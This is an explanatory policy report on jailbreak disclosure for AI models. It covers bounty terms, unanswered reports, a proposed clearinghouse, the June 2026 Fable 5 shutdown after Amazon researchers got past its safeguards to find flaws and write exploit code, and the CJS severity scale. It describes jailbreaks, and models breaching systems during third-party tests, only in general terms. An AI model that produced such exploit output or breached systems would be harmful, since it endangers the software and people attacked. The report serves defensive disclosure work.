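Researchers in Anthropic's biological programme may disclose that the programme exists and that they are part of it. They may not disclose a jailbreak without consent, even if Anthropic has already fixed it. They also may not disclose the test questions, details of the classifiers or the names of other participants. Anthropic can use, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely. It decides at its "sole" discretion which findings count, and sets the payment with an internal rubric.

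The cyber programme pays nothing, but its terms are much closer to the coordinated disclosure that software companies practise. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, and can publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. They can also report it to other affected developers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does. The US government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic badly needed to show that it handled such reports well. No comparable event had forced it to be more open about biology.

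The timing fits, but there is also a good reason to treat the two subjects differently. A browser's maker can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, but nobody can patch a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, so the model's answers remain harmful after the developer has blocked the jailbreak. The test questions are also sensitive because they hint at which steps the developer thinks an attacker would struggle with.

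This is a strong argument for keeping the answers secret permanently, but a much weaker one for stopping a researcher from writing, a year after the fix, that a universal jailbreak existed and that the company took six weeks to deal with it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a weapons-related jailbreak. That is too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for reporting universal biological jailbreaks. But the page doesn't explain whether the sender may publish afterwards, and someone who found the form by chance would have little idea what they were agreeing to.

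### Why developers keep jailbreaks out of their bounties

Google considers a bounty the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave). Its policy also stated that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that complete mitigation may be infeasible, according to Piao and colleagues. OpenAI once took a similar view, writing in its 2024 bounty rules that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

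Google is right that jailbreaks are hard to fix permanently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, so even an imperfect report can be useful. OpenAI and Anthropic now pay tens of thousands of dollars for certain jailbreaks, so they evidently find some of these reports useful.

The point about the user's own session is less convincing, since the people at risk from a jailbreak were usually never in the conversation.

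The work of sorting through reports is a better reason for caution. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reports that large technology companies are receiving floods of poorly researched, AI-generated flaw reports, which make the real flaws harder to find. Jailbreak reports would add to the volume because minor jailbreaks are so common. Mozilla's 0DIN therefore pays relatively little for them. Its *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails, compared with $15,000 for extracting the model's internal parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic limit the number of reports by paying for universal jailbreaks in one subject and vetting participants.

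None of this explains why a company would decline to monitor an inbox for jailbreak reports. Google objects to paying for jailbreaks as if they were ordinary bugs, but a company can read a report without paying for it.

### Reports that nobody answers

Google relies on reporting tools inside its products, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", or fill in a form to report unlawful content. They got no acknowledgement after the thumbs-down, and Google states on the form that it may take no action. Both tools take complaints about a particular answer, so the user has nowhere to describe the method that produced it.

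SpaceXAI has an address for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak to what was then xAI. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

That is the sender's account of one report to one company, and somebody at xAI may have read it and acted on it without replying. But the sender couldn't tell, and so had no basis for deciding whether to try a regulator or another contact at the company. Personal connections are only a limited help. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before launch, and even he finds that developers dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables and don't promise to act.

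Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to the silence. If a company records that it knew about a dangerous jailbreak, someone harmed later could use the record to argue that the company was negligent. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from frontier AI. OpenAI later stopped fully supporting the bill. The incentive is plausible, but the testimony doesn't show that anyone ignored a report because of it. Outsiders can't tell whether a company ignored a report for fear of lawsuits or because its safety team was understaffed.

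Researchers also have legal worries, because testing for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action over research done in good faith. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the reporting policies that mention AI and in 18% of those that don't. A safe harbour may not protect someone who tests for jailbreaks if the policy excludes jailbreaks. In January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that also gives researchers limited exemptions from terms of use. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it covers only systems owned by organisations that adopt it.

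The UK's NCSC and AISI have set out what a company needs before it invites outsiders to report jailbreaks. They drew on the NCSC's advice for ordinary software and AISI's experience judging a public competition to attack AI agents, according to Professional Security. Infosecurity Magazine reported that they broadly welcomed the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties, but with several conditions. The company should already have sound basic security, and it should review its safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds before asking outsiders to look. Participants need a clear definition of success, and each report should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through a unique ID.

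By those standards, OpenAI's five test questions define success well. A thumbs-down button and an inbox that sends only automated replies both do badly on tracking. The two agencies also cautioned that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. They left open how public such a programme should be.

### Narrower NDAs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary until the developer has fixed a jailbreak. They object that the current NDAs last indefinitely and cover almost everything. A participant who finds that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model has no clear right to warn the competitor or tell a government. Under traditional coordinated disclosure, the participant could warn the competitor during the embargo.

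The essay also argues that strict NDAs drive people away. Someone who won't sign may post the jailbreak on social media, and someone who feels cheated may publish it in retaliation. The essay cites Anthropic's own statement that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. How often NDAs have these effects is unknown. The essay's evidence is mostly a critical discussion of OpenAI's biological bounty on the technology forum Hacker News, where one user with relevant interests called signing an NDA "a lot to ask".

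The proposed NDA would keep the harmful answers and the full prompts secret. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix, or after a set period if no fix came. They could also notify governments and any other developer whose model was affected.

These exceptions carry some risk when the subject is weapons. A researcher who warns five companies has to trust all five with the report, and at least one may not read it. Even a general description could help somebody rebuild the attack, particularly if they can use an AI model to try variations. A sensible rule would therefore let researchers disclose that a jailbreak existed, which model it affected, how serious it was and how long the fix took, but require a review before they disclose anything about the technique. Participants could still disclose far more than they can now.

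A company that advertises how well its model resisted testing also has a reason to give a successful jailbreak a low severity grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and to let researchers appeal to an independent specialist. Company leaders could overrule the specialist, but each overruling would appear in published statistics. The draft severity scale from Anthropic and its partners covers only cyber jailbreaks. Publishing a rubric for biology is harder, since a rubric that rewards particular details also reveals which details matter. Researchers could still appeal without a published rubric, because the independent specialist could apply a confidential one.

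### Telling every affected developer

The biologist in the example also hoped to warn other companies. Longpre and colleagues studied how hard that is by comparing 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC, as well as several AI incident databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

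The 12 reporting systems differ widely in what they require. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while the form from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has 53. Three of the systems accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations in some way. Developers rarely seem to pass reports to each other, so a researcher who wants to reach everyone has to fill in each form separately.

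Longpre and colleagues built a tool, FLARE-AI, that replaces these with a single form. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the person to the proper authorities and accepts no report, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers to the first two questions determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, but a thorough report can fill up to 30.

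FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. If the report names a particular model, the tool suggests sending it to the model's developer and to relevant security agencies, coordinators and incident databases. The researcher chooses the recipients, and the tool sends the file to each through its official email address or a direct connection to its systems. Researchers can also download the file and send it themselves. The tool doesn't store reports by default, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws that would be an obvious target for thieves.

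Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes of the tool with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had found before. They haven't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. The tool also can't ensure that developers read the reports it sends. Making reports easy to distribute is also risky, because a working biological jailbreak should go to very few people, and probably not to incident databases.

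FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC, among other places, and CERT/CC has already handled jailbreaks. It published a note in January 2025 on a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another in April on two techniques that worked against chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. A single public note can therefore cover a jailbreak that affects many developers, at least when the details are safe enough to publish.

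Developers can also warn each other directly. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, a page dating from 2024 or earlier, calls for a process for developers to share significant risks and their fixes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the rest. Companies that haven't joined may not hear about it at all.

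Even if all developers learn of a jailbreak at the same time, they may tell the public at different times. In late July 2026 the security firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests, and described this as a single issue. These were failures during testing rather than jailbreaks, but they raised the same problem of coordination. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the four companies disclosed separately and Google went last. An agreed publication date would have prevented the staggered disclosures.

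### An independent clearinghouse

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would receive jailbreaks of any company's models. It would check who the sender was, then grade the jailbreak against a standard rubric, with outside specialists judging whether the model's answers were really dangerous. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix. Afterwards the researcher could publish with credit and collect a reward from a fund that the developers paid into. The organisation would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

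This would solve most of the biologist's problems, because one submission would reach everyone who needed it and the company at fault would no longer decide how serious the flaw was. The statistics would also let governments compare developers, which is hard while each company privately rates the reports it receives.

The main danger of a clearinghouse is that someone could break in and steal its collection of jailbreaks, possibly including working biological jailbreaks for several companies' models. FLARE-AI avoids holding such a collection by not storing reports, but a clearinghouse would have to keep a copy of each jailbreak for a while to grade it or pass it on. It would need much tighter security than an ordinary bounty platform, and might do better to begin with cyber jailbreaks, because a leak of those would be easier to recover from. A clearinghouse that depends on developers to fund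 its rewards may also hesitate to embarrass them.

A clearinghouse would also have less leverage than CERT/CC has with its 45-day disclosure deadline, because no responsible organisation would publish a working biological jailbreak, even if the developer missed the deadline. The clearinghouse could instead publish the developer's name, the severity grade and the number of days the jailbreak had gone unfixed, or take the case to a government with the power to act.

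## How severity is judged, and the Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

A severity grade is useful only if the developer, the person who found the jailbreak and the government would all reach roughly the same one. In June 2026, Anthropic considered a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 minor, while the US government treated it as a threat to national security, and the model was unavailable for more than two weeks. Anthropic then drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks, hoping that companies and governments could discuss future cases in the same terms even if they disagreed.

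### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, which limited the public's access to those abilities.

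Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The government knew about Amazon's report by Friday 12 June. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, wrote that Amazon had "reportedly" shared it with the Trump administration, but did not name a source. Anthropic has said only that the government "became aware" of the report. In its posts, it doesn't say when it first saw the findings or who sent them. Under coordinated disclosure, Amazon would have told Anthropic first and given it time to respond.

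At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an unnamed US official confirmed the department had sent it. The letter imposed export controls, which governments normally use to keep sensitive goods and technology from going abroad. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of US export controls in this way.

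The order left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both for everyone late that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

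### Anthropic's case

Anthropic responded on the night of the shutdown with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already public. It added that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that defenders used this ability every day.

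Anthropic also objected to the standard that the order implied. The US government, AISI and several private organisations had helped it test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that people would find narrow ones. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users, no leading developer could release anything.

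A mathematical proof published that same month supports part of this argument. According to Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible hostile prompt. Every model therefore has a jailbreak, so the existence of one can't alone be a sensible reason to withdraw a model. The proof doesn't show how hard the successful prompts are to find or how much harm they would do.

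Anthropic did not oppose government power to block unsafe models. It wanted a process set out in statute, with published rules and technical evidence, and said the letter met none of those conditions.

By 30 June, Anthropic had test results showing that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified. All eight models that Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. RANE reported that the White House was worried about China gaining access to Mythos 5, but Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, could already identify these particular flaws and write the exploit code.

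These tests are good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique. A technique that yields nothing new on an easy target may still yield something new on a harder one. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but published little about how it had checked this on harder targets.

The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic. Its statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of flaws, and the code first appeared in its post of 30 June. That post described what the technique unlocked as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Shortly afterwards Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers use:

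- Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. They include ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and most work on malware.
- High-risk dual use covers things that security professionals do under contract and criminals do without permission, such as breaking into a network or developing an exploit. It also includes finding flaws that other widely available models can't.
- Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools could find anyway.
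- Benign use includes debugging, installing patches and analysing logs.

Anthropic wants its classifiers to block the first two categories entirely, and they also block much of the third as a safety margin. The flaws that Amazon's researchers found belong in the third category if Anthropic's tests are right. But exploit development belongs in the second, whether or not other models can do it. So in one case the technique seems to have gone beyond the safety margin and produced work that Anthropic meant to block entirely, even if the resulting code was of little use to an attacker.

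### The administration's case

Administration officials said that a trusted partner had found a real bypass, and that Anthropic would not fix it or withdraw the model. If so, the government acted only after a private approach had failed. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes an X post by David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, saying the "hope now is that Anthropic remediates the safety issue", after which Fable 5 could return to general release. The article adds that officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse in the meantime.

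The administration had reasons to be alarmed. Anthropic had said that the underlying model could outdo nearly every human expert at breaking into software. RANE describes Amazon's jailbreak as giving access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic describes it as a narrow bypass of Fable 5. Both products run on the same model, so a broad enough bypass of Fable 5 would amount to access to Mythos 5. The two accounts therefore disagree about how broad the bypass was, and in the first days the main party calling it narrow was Anthropic, the company with the most to lose.

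Governments have some reason to doubt a developer's word on how severe a jailbreak is, given the disputes that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. Amazon had little obvious motive to exaggerate, since it makes money from selling Anthropic's models, although it also builds competing ones. Anthropic produced a fix within eighteen days, which suggests that the request for one was reasonable.

The order was a poor match for the worry. American criminals can use a jailbreak as well as foreign criminals can, and if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have left every American with access to the unfixed model. It also cut off Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped repair the safeguards. It covered Mythos 5 too, although only trusted partners had access to that model, and they were using it for defence. Four days into the shutdown, Stokel-Walker (2026)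 noted in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that the abilities that help an attacker often help a defender too.

Both accounts of whether Anthropic refused to act could be true, even though they seem to contradict each other. Anthropic may have judged the finding harmless and seen no need for an urgent fix. To an official who thought the finding was dangerous, that would look like a refusal. Without an agreed way to grade the jailbreak, neither side could show that the other was being unreasonable.

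### What outsiders concluded

Few people outside the two companies and the government have assessed Amazon's report. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites Katie Moussouris, a security specialist known for her work on bug bounties, in support of Anthropic's view that the technique gave access to routine defensive work. Moussouris said on a podcast that she had reviewed parts of the report.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, examined the safeguards from before and after the fix. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is striking because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had just treated the safeguards as inadequate. But the judgment comes secondhand from Anthropic, whose own safeguards it praises. It also concerns the safeguards as a whole, which could be strong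 overall and still have one serious weakness.

Fable 5 withstood the July tests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but those tests came after the fix, so they can't establish how serious the vulnerability was in June.

### The fix and the promises that came with it

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it does, the user sees a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

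If a filter stopped exactly 99% of attempts and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse, and a hundred near-identical attempts would be fairly easy to spot.

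Resilient Cyber states that CAISI verified the 99% figure. Anthropic's post doesn't go that far, and attributes only the general praise to CAISI.

Tom's Hardware noted that the classifier blocks requests without changing the model's abilities. Fable 5 could still identify the flaws in Amazon's report if a differently worded request got past the classifier. It is also odd that blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. If those flaws were the whole danger, the fix did very little. It makes more sense as protection against the same technique being used on something harder. The drawback for ordinary users is that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during coding and debugging.

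CyberScoop described the return of the models as the result of an agreement with the Commerce Department. The commitments that Anthropic published are broader, and address the US government as a whole:

- Before it releases a model that advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, along with staff to help them.
- When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will quickly investigate and notify the "appropriate government counterparts". It will share the new safeguards for independent testing, and show the government its reports on attackers before publishing them.
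- It will set up teams for joint security research and give the government computing power to carry it out.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all leading developers.

Anthropic also promised to take part in a clearinghouse for software flaws that a 2 June executive order set up across several government agencies. Separately, it is creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it has promised to start deploying temporary defences as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak.

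The second commitment bears most directly on disclosure, but it sets no deadline, names no agency and doesn't define "significant". Anthropic never accepted that Amazon's finding was significant, so on a literal reading, the commitment would have let it receive the same report in July and tell nobody. The commitment also covers disclosure only to the government, not to customers or the public. Legal reporting duties apply regardless of what a company has volunteered.

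### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after Fable 5 returned. It has been developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Whoever grades a jailbreak first scores it on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | A low score | A high score |
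|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on | One flaw only | Many different targets or tasks |
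| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

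The first two axes describe what an attacker gets, and the other two how soon the jailbreak might cause trouble.

Capability gain depends on knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on skill with AI models. A jailbreak scores higher on capability gain if it gives experts new information than if it only helps beginners, and it scores lower if most of the output is wrong and an expert has to pick out the useful parts. A jailbreak that gives an expert hacker a great deal of help but needs hours of delicate prompting each time would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

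The grader adds the four scores and converts the total to a provisional level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so the gap between CJS-3 and CJS-4 is much larger than the gap between CJS-1 and CJS-2.

Adding the scores makes sense if the danger of a jailbreak is roughly the product of how much it helps, how widely it works, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to get. If each score is the logarithm of one of these factors, the sum of the scores is the logarithm of the product, because log(a × b × c × d) = log a + log b + log c + log d. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", so the scores don't give exact ratios.

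The comparison also shows why capability gain needs a special rule when scores are added. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, multiplying by zero makes the total danger zero, but adding zero leaves the points from other factors in place. Consider a trick that makes a model recite hacking methods from any of a hundred old textbooks, works the first time and is widely shared on social media. It would collect points for breadth, ease and discoverability and could reach a high total, although anyone could find the same methods in a library. Under Anthropic's rule, scoring stops if capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

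After the addition, the grader may raise the level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives some reasons for raising it. A narrow, unreliable technique might still have exposed a severe flaw in widely used software. The developer might be unable to block the jailbreak soon because it exploits something basic about how the model works. Or the jailbreak might be much worse when combined with another that hasn't been fixed.

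The one-way rule is sensible when the grader has a commercial interest in the result. If a company could use its judgment to lower grades as well as raise them, it would constantly be tempted to find special reasons why its own CJS-3 was really a CJS-1. Under the rule, some jailbreaks will keep a higher level than they deserve. That seems acceptable, since an exaggerated grade mostly wastes the developer's time, while an understated one can leave a dangerous jailbreak open. However, a company that wants a low grade can still get one by scoring the axes low in the first place.

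### One flaw at different dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j, a free component that a vast amount of software uses to record its own activity. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it caused a worldwide scramble when it became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find this flaw and asks how severe the jailbreak would be at different times.

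Two of its three cases are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find the flaw. The capability gain is then large, because the attacker could not otherwise have found this way into a huge number of servers. The scores on the other axes depend on the technique. A technique that finds only Log4Shell scores zero for breadth, because the draft gives no credit for a single flaw. It also scores zero for discoverability if the person who found it is trustworthy and keeps it secret. The total might then look too low for a jailbreak that had exposed one of the worst software flaws in years, and the grader would use the power to raise the level.

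In the third case, someone uses a jailbreak to get a present-day model to find Log4Shell. The flaw is now well known and every security scanner detects it, so the attacker gains nothing. Scoring stops at the first axis, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if the technique is public and works every time.

The model does the same thing in all three cases, but the jailbreaks from 2021 rank above the present-day one because other tools can now do the same. A CJS level therefore means little without a date. It can also change quickly, since scanners can start detecting a newly public flaw within days.

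By the same reasoning, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. An official who accepted the scale might still object that the report showed only what the researchers happened to try. The proper test would be whether the same technique could get Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model can.

The draft's scoring order makes this objection harder to resolve. The breadth axis covers whether a technique also works on other targets, but a zero for capability gain ends the scoring before breadth is considered. A researcher who demonstrates a powerful technique on an easy target, perhaps to avoid creating anything dangerous, could therefore receive a CJS-0. The obvious fix is to require testing the technique on a hard target before assigning a zero.

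### Weak points in the scale

The companies that drafted the scale would be among the first graded on it. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors scoring their own flaws, which some of them do, and thinks an independent body would have more credibility. Anthropic's position was especially delicate, since it proposed the scale just after losing its newest models over a jailbreak that would probably rate at or near the bottom. Measuring a jailbreak by what it adds to an attacker's existing tools is still a reasonable principle. But because of the conflict of interest, someone other than the developer should score the first axis, where a zero is enough to determine the overall rating.

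A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once it is public. This is a reasonable way to describe risk, since a secret technique is less likely to be used. But if a law or company policy required disclosure above a certain severity level, a developer could keep a jailbreak below the threshold, and so avoid disclosing it, by keeping it secret, for instance by having the researcher sign an NDA. A threshold for telling regulators should therefore leave discoverability out or assume that the technique will leak. Discoverability makes more sense for deciding how fast to work on a fix.

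The moving baseline causes trouble when a rival's model has weak safeguards. Anthropic counts "widely available tools (including other, weaker AI models)" as part of what an attacker already has. Its draft is unclear on whether this includes what those models will do once jailbroken. If it does, one careless developer would lower the official severity of jailbreaks for the whole industry. Anthropic took the stricter view in June, when it pointed out that other models could find the flaws without a bypass. The scale would be better if Anthropic made that view explicit in it.

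A falling grade can also mislead people who compare figures over time. If a developer reports ten CJS-3 jailbreaks one year and two the next, its safeguards may have improved, or other companies' models may have caught up with its own. To tell the difference, a reader needs to know which tools the grader used for comparison each time.

The scale covers only cyber attacks, and the Log4Shell example suggests why it would be hard to extend to biology. Finding Log4Shell is harmless today partly because defenders have had years to patch it, and publicity helped them do so. Publicity about a dangerous biological method would also reduce the "capability gain" from a jailbreak that revealed it, because the method would be available elsewhere, but it wouldn't make anyone safer. The scale also excludes fraud and scams that don't involve hacking, and tricks that get Claude to reveal its standing instructions,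 which Anthropic publishes anyway.

### What CVSS can teach

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, owns CVSS, and the current version is 4.0, according to the bug bounty company Intigriti. A CVSS score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do. For nearly two decades, vendors, customers and regulators have used the system to mean roughly the same thing by a "critical" flaw.

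CVSS and CJS treat time differently. Log4Shell still has the maximum CVSS base score of 10, even though every scanner can now detect it. This is reasonable for a software flaw, because an unpatched server is as exposed today as it was in 2021. CJS grades how much a model adds to the help an attacker can get elsewhere, and that amount shrinks as other sources appear. A notice to customers could therefore correctly list a critical software flaw alongside a CJS-0 jailbreak.

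CVSS is more useful as a warning about how people use scores. For years the US government and many private companies set patching deadlines mainly by CVSS score. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone is no better than choosing at random. A high score means that a flaw would be bad if someone exploited it, but most flaws never attract an attacker. In directive BOD 26-04, CISA has since replaced CVSS as the basis for its deadlines with SSVC, a decision framework that considers factors such as whether attackers are already using the flaw.

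Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that an organisation using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work CVSS requires.

The CJS axes also leave out whether anyone is using the jailbreak. Anthropic treats active use as important when it decides how to respond, and its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that is already doing devastating damage to power grids or banks. But the level doesn't record active use, so a regulator that received only the level would miss the most urgent fact about the case. EPSS has no obvious equivalent for jailbreaks, because it learns from large public records of attacks, and the developer of a hosted model holds most of the records of attacks on it.

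The axes also don't account for where the model is running or what it is connected to. Resilient Cyber expects developers to leave that judgment to their customers, and expects most customers not to make it, because few ever adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances. Customers would have a better chance of making it if the developer gave them the score on each axis, since a single level doesn't show whether a jailbreak is rated high because it is powerful or because it is easy.

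### Competing scales

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had already reached version 0.8 when Anthropic published its CJS proposal. AIVSS covers many more problems than jailbreaks, including poisoned training data and AI agents that act against their users' wishes, and it draws on both the SSVC framework and CVSS. The newsletter Resilient Cyber suggests merging CJS into AIVSS so that each developer and regulator doesn't have its own scale. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS and acknowledges the bias. The founders also include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US government agencies, so AIVSS involves developers as well as people from outside the developers, whom CJS lacks.

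In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. Anthropic's draft has close counterparts to all three criteria. A scale from the Forum would be more likely to be widely adopted than one that a single company published after a dispute. But the Forum's members would still be grading jailbreaks of their own models unless they let someone else do the scoring.

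## What must be reported to regulators

Reporting laws in the European Union and the United States mostly list particular harms, and a jailbreak that nobody has misused isn't one of them. China's rule instead depends on whether the model's output or the user's conduct was illegal.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's reporting duty applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The chapter is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

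*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "relevant information about serious incidents", along with possible remedies, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

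The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the Commission has drafted guidance on them, but only for a separate duty on makers of high-risk AI systems.

Commitment 9 of the Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
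- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model)
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to the harm is enough to start it.

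Cybersecurity breaches have their own deadline in the Code but don't appear in Article 3(49) of the Act. A developer could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the harms that article lists. A large theft of personal data would probably qualify anyway, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

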